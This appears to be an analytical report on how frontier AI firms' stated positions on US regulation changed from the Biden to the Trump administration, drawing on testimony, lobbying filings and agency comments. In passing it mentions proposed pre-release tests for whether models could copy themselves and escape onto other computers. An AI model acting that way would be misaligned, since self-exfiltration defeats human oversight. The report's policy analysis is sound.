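# How frontier AI firms' positions on regulation change when the governing party changes

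## The firms, the records they leave and three explanations for a change of position

A frontier AI firm is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Governments began seriously considering how to regulate these firms after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the firms have taken part in the debate since its first months. Their executives testify before legislatures, their policy staff write to agencies and their lobbyists meet officials. Some firms, or the people who run them, also spend money on elections.

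A firm's stated position is what it says on the record that it wants from regulation, which may differ from what it prefers in private. Stated positions have changed since 2023, in some cases around January 2025, when Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeded Joe Biden, a Democrat. Firms may have been telling each government what it liked to hear. They may instead have been responding to changes in the technology, the competition and the bills before Congress over the same months. Or a firm may have held one view throughout while the politics around it changed. Which explanation is right matters to legislators who count on a firm's support, because they need some idea of how long it will last. It therefore also matters for durable oversight, meaning rules and institutions that keep working after the government that made them, or the firms that backed them, change course.

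### Six firms and four Congresses

Six companies make up the group. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes the Gemini models, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for years let anyone download and run its Llama models by publishing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Microsoft was an early investor in OpenAI, sells access to OpenAI's models and trains its own. Elon Musk's xAI makes the Grok models. It took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after merging with Musk's rocket company SpaceX (Moon, 2026, *xAI Is Now Officially Known As SpaceXAI*), so most of its record on regulation is under the name xAI.

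The same bill can affect the firms differently because their businesses differ. For example, a rule that holds developers responsible for what others do with their models most burdens companies that publish their models' weights. Google, Meta and Microsoft also lobby on antitrust, privacy and many other issues, so their total lobbying spending is a weaker guide to their AI lobbying than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

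Control of the US government can change when a new Congress convenes, on 3 January of every odd year, and when a new president takes office, on 20 January.

| Period | President | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to January 2023 | Biden | Democratic | Democratic, through the vice-president's tie-breaking vote |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | Biden | Republican | Democratic |
| January 2025 to January 2027 | Trump | Republican | Republican |
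| From January 2027 | Trump | Democratic | Democratic |

ChatGPT appeared only weeks before the first of these periods ended, so the record of lobbying over frontier AI effectively begins under a divided government. The last row needs care because a midterm election can change the majority in either chamber without changing who holds the presidency, as USAFacts' *Divided government definition* notes. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) counts 260 House seats for them, with two races still open. Trump keeps his veto, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) notes that legislation will almost certainly need his support to become law. A firm stating its position in December 2026 therefore has to consider both a Republican president and an incoming Democratic Congress.

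The presidency changed party twice over the period, but the first change, in January 2021, came before there was much debate about AI regulation. That leaves only one usable change of president.

### Lobbying reports and trade associations

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a company with its own lobbyists to register with Congress once its lobbying costs pass $16,000 in a quarter. It must then file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) lists the contents: general issue codes, the specific issues, the chambers and agencies that the lobbyists contacted, the lobbyists' names and any foreign interest. The list does not include the company's position, so two firms that lobbied on opposite sides of a bill can report the same issues and contacts.

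The U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two*, the instructions for that part of the form, requires filers to list a bill's number, its title and the sections of interest. A company that cares only about the liability section of an AI bill should therefore name that section, but a reader still cannot tell whether the company wants it strengthened or removed.

Some states do collect lobbying clients' positions on bills. Colorado requires professional lobbyists to report each client's position on each bill. They must also report and date every change of position, up to five a month, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Legislative Positions*. The categories include amending and monitoring as well as support and opposition, which suits AI bills because firms often want them passed in a weaker form. Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026),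 a chart from a New York watchdog group, adds examples from Montana, Nebraska, Wisconsin and Idaho. New York has no such requirement, but a bill pending there in April 2026 would create one, according to Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026). A federal rule like Colorado's would settle many disputes about which AI firms changed position and when.

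The dollar figures are good-faith estimates, which filers round to the nearest $10,000. They leave out lobbying of state officials and "grassroots" lobbying, such as advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives, unless the firm chooses to report under the tax code's definitions, in which case it must include both. A firm that chooses the tax-code method must use it for a full calendar year but can then switch, so a jump in its total from one year to the next may come from a change of method. Two firms' totals may also cover different activities because the firms use different methods.

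Lobbying filings can also omit people who lobby. A chief executive who travels to Washington to meet a cabinet secretary does not count as a lobbyist unless lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of his or her working time for the company over three months. The company includes the cost of the trip in its total lobbying spending but does not list the executive as a lobbyist. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviews lobbying filings, but the law does not require it to identify organisations that failed to register.

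When a trade association hires lobbyists, the law treats the association, not its members, as the client. The registration has to name a member only if that member contributed more than $5,000 to the quarter's lobbying and actively helped plan or supervise it. Even then, a public membership list on the association's website can usually replace the disclosure. A member's own lobbying total includes the share of its dues that goes to lobbying, but that share is not listed separately. A firm can therefore welcome a bill under its own name while paying an association that opposes it, and no single filing will show both.

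### Testimony, executives' statements and election money

Testimony before a congressional committee has strengths that a lobbying report lacks, because a named person publicly answers questions that the firm did not write, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. But the majority party largely decides who testifies and about what, so the sample of witnesses changes when the majority changes. A firm that isn't invited leaves no testimony, and readers can't infer its views from that. Witnesses can also commit their firm to very little, since almost anyone can support "sensible regulation". Such support is informative only when the witness names a duty, a regulator or a bill.

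Executives' interviews, essays and social media posts are the most plentiful record and the least binding. Executives may speak for the company or only for themselves, and the two are hard to separate when one person dominates a firm, as Musk does xAI. Remarks made to investors and to safety researchers in the same week may also differ in emphasis without either being false.

Election spending is harder to dismiss as mere talk. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It must report its donors, but a donor can be another organisation that keeps its own donors private. Its advertisements need not mention AI. A donation to a super PAC shows whom the donor wants in office, and is at most weak evidence of which clauses of a bill the donor could accept. The donation may also come from an executive personally rather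 than from the firm.

*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) found that, across US companies, lobbying spending rises in the first year after an inauguration and donations rise during campaigns, while public stances follow no clear pattern over the electoral cycle. An AI firm that spent more on lobbying in 2025 than in 2024 may therefore only have been doing what US companies usually do after an inauguration.

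### Comments to agencies

A federal agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them before it issues the final version. It often issues a request for information first, in which it asks for comments before it has settled on a policy. Most comments appear on a public website under the commenter's name. These comments are probably the best source for a history of firms' stated positions, because a firm writes them at length, on a known date, to a known government.

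Firms have good reason to take commenting seriously. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset that links 42.3 million comments to 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones, found that when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording 11 to 26 percent of the time. But that figure covers all kinds of rulemaking, and much of the commenting on AI has come earlier, before there was draft text to rewrite.

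In November 2026, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues published *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, the largest study of AI comments by type of commenter. They wanted to know what evidence commenters give regulators, and whether industry uses comments to swamp regulators with technical information. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for AI terms and kept the dockets (the files of a proposed rule or request for information) that dealt closely with AI and led to some government response. That left 13,698 comments in 40 dockets at 10 agencies. They then dropped comments of less than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, leaving 2,664 comments.

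A language model extracted the citations from each comment, and the researchers checked the results against 101 documents they had marked up by hand. They sorted commenters into six types and sources into four: research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Longer comments cite more, so their statistical model holds length constant. It also accounts for some organisations commenting repeatedly and some dockets attracting more citations.

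Businesses cited less than every other kind of commenter except individuals. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as much as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. The gap was widest for research, which universities cited at roughly eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, and Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms making the informal case and associations the legal one. They also see a conflict between how little businesses cite and how often industry calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

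That last criticism seems fair, but the study supports little beyond it. Its "business" category covers 709 comments from companies of all kinds, with no separate result for the six frontier firms. The website category may include a company's own technical reports, so some sources that look informal could be substantial. The study also doesn't measure whether the citations had any effect on regulators.

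Tran and colleagues coded the evidence in each comment but not which options the commenter endorsed. This is the main limit of their data for studying whether firms changed their minds, which still requires reading the comments. A firm that includes four citations in its comment might be asking for licensing or for no law at all, and it could cite the same papers to two administrations in support of opposite requests.

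Another difficulty is that agencies write the questions. If one administration asks how to manage the risks of AI and the next asks which rules hold back American companies, a firm's answers will differ even if its view has not changed. The fairest comparison is to take one demand, such as a duty to test models before release, and check whether the firm made it both times. If the firm dropped the demand from a document that had room for it, that is some evidence that its position changed, though weaker than an open reversal.

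### Three explanations and what each predicts

Strategic positioning means stating the position that brings the best treatment from those who hold power or are expected to. If this explains a firm's record, the firm's position should move toward the new government's preference when the government changes, and move back if the old preference returns. These shifts should follow elections and inaugurations, or sometimes slightly precede them, because firms also follow polls. The firm should also ask two governments with different preferences for different things in the same month. Records that take little effort to produce, such as speeches, should change first.

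A stable conviction is a view on regulation that a firm keeps when the government changes and when holding it hurts the firm's interests. A firm with such a conviction should make the same request in Washington under either party, and roughly the same request in Brussels or London. A firm that opposed binding rules under Biden, under Trump and in Europe would also have a stable conviction.

A consistent position is weak evidence of what a firm believes if the firm loses nothing by holding it. A firm may back strict rules for years because it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals cannot, which looks the same from the outside as a belief in safety. Costly signals are better evidence. These are acts that a firm would be unlikely to take unless it held the view, because they lose it money, customers or favour. Public opposition to a bill that the president wants could be one. A large donation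 often is not, even though it costs money, because strategic positioning would also lead a firm to fund the likely winner.

The remaining explanation is changed circumstances, meaning that a firm's position moved because capabilities, competition or the proposed bill changed, not because the party in power did. The firm should then move soon after an event it can name, even where the government stayed the same. Its reason should also apply across countries. If a firm says that its newest models are dangerous enough to need outside testing, that is as true in London as in Washington. The position should not revert when a new party wins, because a change of government does not make the models less capable.

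In practice the explanations overlap. A firm with a real conviction may still choose arguments its audience likes. It may talk about catastrophe to one government and about competition with China to another while asking both for the same law, so only what it asks for shows whether its position has changed.

### A scale for stated positions

Scoring requests from 0 to 4 by how much a firm would let the law require makes them easier to compare across firms and years. The positions in the table are invented for illustration. The last column gives a familiar equivalent from another industry.

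| Strength | The firm supports | Invented example | Comparable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No binding rules | "Congress should pass no law on how companies develop AI models." | None |
| 1 | Voluntary measures only | "Developers should sign a public pledge to test their models." | Film age ratings in the US |
| 2 | Disclosure duties | "The law should make developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents." | Nutrition labels |
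| 3 | Mandatory testing | "The law should require outside tests for dangerous capabilities." | Laboratory tests for children's toys |
| 4 | Approval or a licence before release | "No one should release a frontier model until a regulator approves it." | New medicines |

The score for each record reflects the strongest duty that the firm asks for or accepts in it. Silence gets no score, because a firm that has not spoken has not taken position 0. Averages of the scores may be misleading because the steps are not equal in size. Going from 1 to 2 means accepting law where there was none, and going from 3 to 4 gives the government a veto over a product.

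Preemption means that a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. A firm may ask Congress for mandatory testing, which scores a 3, on condition that Congress also overrides every state AI law. Whether oversight then increases depends on which state laws were in force and whether the federal requirement ever takes effect. A firm that wants preemption first and a federal standard later is asking for less law in the meantime.

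### Why one change of government is not enough

Suppose that a firm's position is the sum of its conviction, a response to the government and an effect of circumstances:

position = conviction + weight × government's stance + effect of circumstances

The weight measures how far the firm shifts its position toward the government's. The numbers in this example are invented. The government's stance runs from −2 (hostile to binding rules) to +2 (eager for them). In year 1 the government is at +2 and the firm's position on the strength scale is 3. In year 2 a new government is at −2 and the firm's position is 1. The effect of circumstances is assumed to be zero in year 1, so its value in year 2 measures the change between the two years. At least three different explanations fit these numbers.

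| Account | Conviction | Weight | Circumstances in year 2 | Position in year 1 | Position in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning only | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Circumstances only | 3 | 0 | −2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 |
| Some of both | 2.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 | 2.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1 |

Conviction is the same in both years, so subtracting year 1 from year 2 removes it and leaves −2 = −4 × weight + circumstances. This is one equation with two unknowns, so any weight will satisfy it if the effect of circumstances is chosen to match. More speeches and filings from the same two years would make the observed 3 and 1 more certain, but they would not show how much of the two-step fall is due to each cause.

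Comparing the firm's positions before two governments in the same year does help. Suppose that in year 2 the firm also comments on a proposal abroad, where the government's stance is +2. Conviction and circumstances are the same in both places, so any difference between the two comments comes from the weight. If the firm only positions itself, its position abroad should be 3. If only circumstances moved it, its position abroad should be 1, the same as at home. Under the mixed account, it should be 2. Once the weight is known, the equation above gives the effect of circumstances.

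The other useful comparison follows one firm under an unchanged government. Suppose that the government at −2 is still in office in year 3, with the same stance, and the firm's position rises from 1 to 2. The government term is the same in years 2 and 3, so the rise must come from circumstances, such as a frightening new capability or a better bill. The rise is not direct evidence about the fall between years 1 and 2, but it can test the reason the firm gave for that fall. If the firm blamed foreign competition, and competition grew fiercer in year 3, the rise is hard to reconcile with that reason.

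Real cases are less clear-cut. Circumstances differ between countries, because a foreign bill is never identical to the domestic one and a firm may have more to lose in one market than in another. Firms also know that officials in one capital read what they tell officials in another, which limits how much the two versions can differ. And a new government introduces its own bills. A firm that objects to a badly drafted clause in one of them is responding to circumstances, but the clause would not exist without the election.

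An administration can also change its stance between elections, while the same party stays in power, which gives another chance to see whether the firms follow. From January 2027 the formula needs separate terms for the president and Congress. A firm that wants something from both will be addressing two audiences with different views, about the same bills and on the same day. That is closer to the two-government comparison than anything in Washington since Trump returned to office.

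## 2023 and 2024: calls for federal rules under the Biden administration

In 2023 the frontier AI firms were addressing a Democratic president and a Senate in which members of both parties wanted to regulate AI. No bill on frontier models was close to passing Congress, so the firms were mostly describing laws they would like or could accept, and seldom responding to a bill that might soon become law.

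### OpenAI and Microsoft ask for licences

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. When John Kennedy, a Republican senator, asked which rules he would make, Altman said he wanted a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. His proposal scores a 4, the top of the strength scale.

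Altman narrowed the request under questioning. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), not for models with the capabilities of the time. He said artificial general intelligence might take a long time to arrive. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that went into a model, but that he preferred one based on what the model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules.

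Altman's written testimony was looser still, because it offered registration as an alternative to licensing. Registration would score a 2, since it only requires developers to tell the government that a model exists. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months before the hearing, and his proposal would not clearly have required a licence for it.

Pillsbury, a law firm, counted the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Graham compared AI developers to the builders of nuclear power plants and asked Sam Altman of OpenAI whether they should need a licence too. Altman said that OpenAI had been calling for this. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside Altman, told Graham that the country did not need such an agency, and he replied that he could not understand her answer. She wanted existing regulators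 to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, and conceded only that some tools might need a licence.

Montgomery's experience suggests that a witness who opposed a new agency could expect a few minutes of uncomfortable questioning. Altman's support for one had no downside for him at the hearing. His testimony would be expected under either strategic positioning or stable conviction, so it can't show which explains his position.

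Microsoft took a similar position nine days later, when it published a blueprint for governing AI. A Fortune headline of 25 May 2023 described it as a call for rules like banks' safeguards against fraud and terrorism. Banks check who their customers are, and a cloud company could similarly check who rents its computers. In June, Microsoft called for licensing requirements for both foundation models (large models that other products build on) and infrastructure providers in a comment to the Commerce Department, according to a later summary by NTIA, the department's communications policy agency. This position also scores a 4. Microsoft would probably have needed both kinds of licence, since it ran the data centres on which OpenAI trained its models.

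Elon Musk's request was vaguer. After a closed Senate forum in September 2023, he told reporters that AI needed a regulator to act as a referee. He did not say what the referee should be able to require or forbid, so his remark gets no score. He had announced xAI only that July, and the company had barely begun to take positions on regulation.

### The June 2023 comments and Amodei's testimony

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had opened a request for comment on AI accountability in April. NTIA (2023) asked which self-regulatory or regulatory measures would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are safe, legal and trustworthy. It set a deadline of 12 June and received more than 1,440 comments. According to NTIA's account, its questions covered regulatory requirements "such as audits or licensing", so firms that did not ask for licensing had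 a clear opportunity to do so.

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing "for future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". Developers might need a licence to create a model likely to prove more capable than models "previously shown to be safe". Licence holders might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt strong security. OpenAI also suggested that developers might disclose large training runs to the government, and that licensing computing providers could help with enforcement. It presented most of these details as possibilities and said that many questions about the design remained open. But the comment repeated Altman's request to the Senate in writing, to a second part of the government. The score is again 4.

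Anthropic did not ask for a licence. Its main recommendations, in Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), were these:

- Companies should have to disclose how they evaluate their models and what they find, though not always publicly.
- Developers should register large training runs confidentially with their national government before training starts, including the model's specifications and their safety plans.
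- External red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, should be compulsory before the release of an advanced model.
- If a model exceeds a set risk threshold and its safeguards are insufficient, the developer should halt deployment and notify regulators.

Anthropic wanted the disclosure rules in the near term but the red-teaming rule only once good outside testers were available because most people with the skills to do this testing worked inside AI companies. It also warned against making developers liable for every harm their models cause and against requiring them to explain their models' inner workings, which no developer could yet do. The comment scores a 3.

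Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a stronger version of the request to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, based his case on a six-month study of biological weapons by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. They asked whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge that an attacker can't find on Google. Models at the time filled in some of the missing steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected that models could fill in all of them within two or three years unless developers added safeguards.

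He therefore wanted new models to pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, oversee the process. He also wanted developers, including Anthropic, to meet strict cybersecurity standards. He told the senators that such testing might slow AI development substantially, but said this "may be a necessary outcome".

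Requiring a model to pass a test is close to requiring a licence, since somebody has to decide whether it passed. But Amodei did not say that a regulator would have to approve each release, so his testimony also scores a 3, near the upper end of that score. His remark about a slowdown is slightly better evidence of conviction than Altman's support for licences, because few companies volunteer that a law they want might delay their own products. Still, Anthropic risked little by saying so while no such law was expected.

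Google argued against a new agency. In its comment, part of which Newsio (2023) reproduced, it preferred a "hub-and-spoke approach", with NIST advising the regulators of each industry, to a "Department of AI". Its reason was that AI raises different issues in banking and in health care, where the existing regulators have the expertise. Google's position scores below 4 for the models themselves, since it wanted no general AI regulator to license them. A more exact score is difficult because the passage does not specify what regulators should require, which in health care could range from a leaflet to full approval.

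Google and Amodei both gave NIST a central role, but NIST writes standards and cannot enforce them. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out that Congress would have had to give it more power. This mattered more for Amodei's plan than for Google's, which would have left enforcement to the industry regulators.

### Would licensing have shut out rivals?

Critics in 2023 argued that licensing would protect the companies that proposed it. The Washington Examiner reported that many free-market advocates and some in the industry believed a single AI agency would harm innovation and strengthen incumbents. Licences could also hold back open-source developers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sided with Google in *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’* It objected that AI products would be considered "guilty until proven innocent" and would need costly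 certification before reaching the market.

OpenAI replied that the rules would apply to very few companies. Altman told the senators that only a small number of firms could train such models and that oversight should focus on those firms, including OpenAI and Microsoft (GeekWire, 2023). In its June comment, OpenAI added that any new regulation should let everyone compete fairly.

The strength of this reply depends on where the threshold lies, and OpenAI had described more than one. In a hypothetical example, capability is a single score, and regulators have already found a model that scores 100 to be safe. The leading firm plans a model that would score 120, while a newcomer whose best model scores 60 plans one that would score 90.

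| Who needs a licence | Leader's model (120) | Newcomer's model (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone above a fixed threshold of 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone above the best model already shown to be safe (100) | Yes | No |

Critics object that under the fixed threshold, a newcomer must pay for tests and lawyers just as it starts to compete, probably out of a much smaller income. An exemption for small projects does not solve this problem. Altman's suggested computing threshold would work this way, although he expected the number to change over time. The other rule, which follows the wording of OpenAI's June comment, burdens whoever is ahead and lets followers catch up without a licence. This could be unsafe, because a model may be safe only because of its developer's safeguards, and a rival's model that is no more capable might lack them.

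The charge about open source is harder to answer. Altman's exemption covered only open models below the threshold, so a company that wanted to publish the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones would have needed a licence. A cautious agency might well have refused, because it could withdraw a licence from a company that ran its model on its own servers but could not recall weights that people had downloaded. The licence requirement threatened Meta more than the other five firms.

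The firms' positions roughly matched their commercial interests. OpenAI and Microsoft, which were ahead in mid-2023, asked the government to require licences. Google, which was trying to catch up with ChatGPT through its chatbot Bard, did not. Anthropic fits this pattern less well, because it wanted compulsory tests even though it was a young company with far less money than Google to pay for them. The pattern doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to exclude competitors, since a company that sincerely feared its future models would also have asked for rules that started with frontier models.

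### The voluntary commitments and the executive order

Without waiting for Congress, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. xAI, which had been publicly announced nine days earlier, did not take part.

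Signing scores a 1, and it required little change of plan from some signers. OpenAI had told NTIA in June that companies could make voluntary commitments on testing and on the origin of content before new laws took effect. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, commended the administration for acting, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a summary of the July hearing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Amodei said at the hearing that a law could go further than the commitments by making the tests compulsory for all models and requiring models to pass them.

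President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its main requirement for frontier firms relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from companies for national defence. Developers had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, how they protected its weights, and how it performed in red-team tests. NTIA described the models above this threshold as "more capable than any yet released".

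The order did not require models to pass any test, and developers did not need permission to release them. It rates a 2 on the strength scale. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for a 4 and Anthropic for a 3, so the order required less of these three firms than they had said they would accept. Its reporting duty resembled Anthropic's June proposal that developers report large training runs in confidence, and OpenAI's suggestion that they disclose them. The three firms' compliance therefore does not show whether they had meant their larger requests. Google had not asked for such reports when it argued for industry regulators, and the duty went beyond the promises Meta had signed in July. The order does not change either firm's score, because a firm can comply with a legal duty without supporting it. Later presidents can also revoke an executive order, and Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

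The order also told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful models with publicly available weights. The department requested public comment in NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, and the firms said more about their positions in response. Until then, Microsoft and OpenAI, which mostly kept their models closed, had driven much of the discussion in Washington. Axios (2024) described the consultation as a chance for Meta and Google to be heard.

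Meta (2024) called open source the "foundation of U.S. innovation and global technological leadership". It argued that openness makes products better and safer, speeds up innovation and enlarges the market, and it wanted the US government to support responsible open-source AI at home and in international bodies. The safety claim conflicts with Amodei's earlier warning, in testimony, that attackers could repurpose open models once they became powerful enough. Both claims could be true, but of different models. Openness lets more people find flaws, which helps most when the flaws are fixable and the worst misuse is mild.

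Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) took a middle position. Google presented itself as one of the few companies to have released both leading closed models, such as Gemini, and smaller open models, called Gemma. That gave it some reason to resist rules favouring either approach.

OpenAI (2024) began its own comment by saying there are "many paths to safe and beneficial AI" and stressed innovation and free-market competition. Its policy planning head, David Robinson, spoke at an NTIA event on the day the comments were due. Communications Daily (2024) reported that he wanted a framework for AI foundation models similar to those for nuclear reactors and household energy appliances, with disclosure standards coming first. Reactors need a licence and appliances mostly need a label, so the comparison covers almost the whole strength scale. By March 2024, ten months before the presidency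 changed hands, OpenAI had not withdrawn its request for licensing but seems to have been putting less weight on it.

### How much of the industry asked for regulation?

Later accounts often describe 2023 as the year the AI industry asked the government to regulate it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wrote that companies spent the year insisting they were "pro-regulation". These accounts are true in a weak sense, since nearly all the technology groups that commented to NTIA agreed that AI needed some sort of regulation, according to the Washington Examiner.

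Much of the industry did not call for binding rules on frontier models. Imbue, an AI company, analysed the NTIA comments and found that corporations and industry groups generally pushed for self-regulation. Those open to government rules usually wanted them as narrow as possible. The data company Scale AI told NTIA that existing rules already covered some uses of AI, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023) favoured filling gaps in existing law. Fortune (2023) reported that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wanted the main companies to agree among themselves to avoid a "race to the bottom". He thought early government regulation would be too restrictive.

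The six frontier firms disagreed too. The table gives the strongest request each made in 2023 and early 2024.

| Firm | Request | What it would have covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences from a new agency | Future models more capable than those already shown to be safe | 4 |
| Microsoft | Licences from a new agency | Foundation models and infrastructure providers | 4 |
| Anthropic | Compulsory outside tests and registration of large training runs | New and more powerful models | 3 |
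| Google | Existing regulators, with advice from NIST | Uses of AI in each industry | Below 4, no duty named |
| Meta | Voluntary commitments and government support for open models | Its own future models | 1 |
| xAI | A "referee", requested by Musk | Not stated | None |

Two of the six asked for licensing. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not, although NTIA had raised the subject.

The requests also differ in how soon they would have affected the firm making them. The licences OpenAI proposed would have applied to future models, through an agency that Congress had not yet created. A firm can support such a law for years without changing anything it does. Anthropic's proposed disclosure rules could have applied to models it was already selling. This makes them a better test of its willingness to accept regulation, even though they score lower than a licence. Its proposed testing rules could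 not have taken effect until outside testers were available.

This gap between future and present rules complicates the accusation that OpenAI reversed itself to please a new government. The AI Now Institute noted that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision in fifteen months. The provision was part of SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI opposed in August 2024, when Biden was still president and Democrats governed California. Trump's return to office can't have caused that opposition, although OpenAI may have been looking ahead to the November election. It is equally plausible that Altman had endorsed a licence for models that did not yet exist, whereas SB 1047 was a finished bill that would impose duties on the next models. By May 2025 he was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025)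 called this testimony "worlds away" from his first appearance.

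## 2025: what the same firms told the Trump administration

In January 2025 President Trump replaced Biden's executive order on AI with his own, which called for an AI Action Plan. On 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain. NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, says in *Comments Received in Response to* that OSTP wanted to know which actions would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. The comment period closed on 15 March. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments that month, and NITRD later posted 10,068 after removing duplicates.

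The companies had a good idea of what the administration wanted to hear. In February, Vice-President J.D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. OpenAI and Google both quoted his speech approvingly in their submissions.

Competition also changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that OpenAI judged to be no better than several American models. The Trump administration took office the same month, so a firm that wanted lighter rules in March could have been responding to the new government or to the new competitor.

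### Licences and mandatory tests

The table sets each firm's strongest request under Biden beside its position in the first months of Trump's second term. It omits xAI, which had no position to score in 2023.

| Firm | 2023 and early 2024 | Score | March to May 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for the most capable future models | 4 | A voluntary partnership with the Commerce Department | 1 |
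| Microsoft | Licences for foundation models and infrastructure providers | 4 | Support for NIST and for laws against AI fraud, but no approval before release | Below 4, no duty on developers named |
| Anthropic | Compulsory outside tests, once good testers were available | 3 | Compulsory tests, if evidence shows critical security risks | 3, with a condition |
| Google | Existing regulators, with advice from NIST | Below 4, no duty named | Existing rules for uses of AI, voluntary tests for frontier models | 1 for frontier models |
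| Meta | Voluntary commitments and support for open models | 1 | No restrictions on open models | 0 for open models |

OpenAI changed its position the most. In the company's submission of 13 March, its head of global affairs proposed that AI companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" (Lehane, 2025). The government could test models at its own secure sites and compare them with foreign ones. Companies that took part would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and exemption from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI no longer mentioned a licence for developing powerful models.

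The tests were a small concession. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that OpenAI and most of the other leading firms had already agreed to something similar under Biden. In 2023 the firms had promised tests without any change in the law in return, but now OpenAI wanted relief from state regulation in exchange.

Anthropic kept its request for compulsory testing but added a condition. In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that developers "should be required to test their systems" if there is evidence that AI poses critical risks to national security. The government would first need the experts, computers and test methods to produce and judge that evidence. This makes the requirement less immediate than in 2023, because somebody must now decide that the evidence is strong enough. Anthropic supplied some of the evidence itself,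 reporting that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development.

Anthropic softened or dropped other requests from its 2023 comment. It had wanted companies to be required to disclose how they evaluate their models, but in 2025 it asked the administration to "encourage" them to share more. It did not repeat its proposals that developers register large training runs and halt deployment when a model exceeds a risk threshold.

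Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Meyer reported that mass firings had hit both the institute and NIST, so the request went against the direction of policy, although Anthropic risked little. When the finished plan appeared that summer, Anthropic praised much of it but still called for "AI development transparency standards". That suggests it still wanted disclosure despite its milder wording in March, though such standards need not be legally binding.

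Google still preferred industry regulators to a new AI agency, as it had in 2023. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025) called for regulation that focused on particular applications and built on each industry's existing rules. For frontier models, Google proposed "voluntary technical evaluations" under NIST and the Commerce Department. It opposed broad disclosure requirements, which it said could expose trade secrets and help attackers get around a model's protections.

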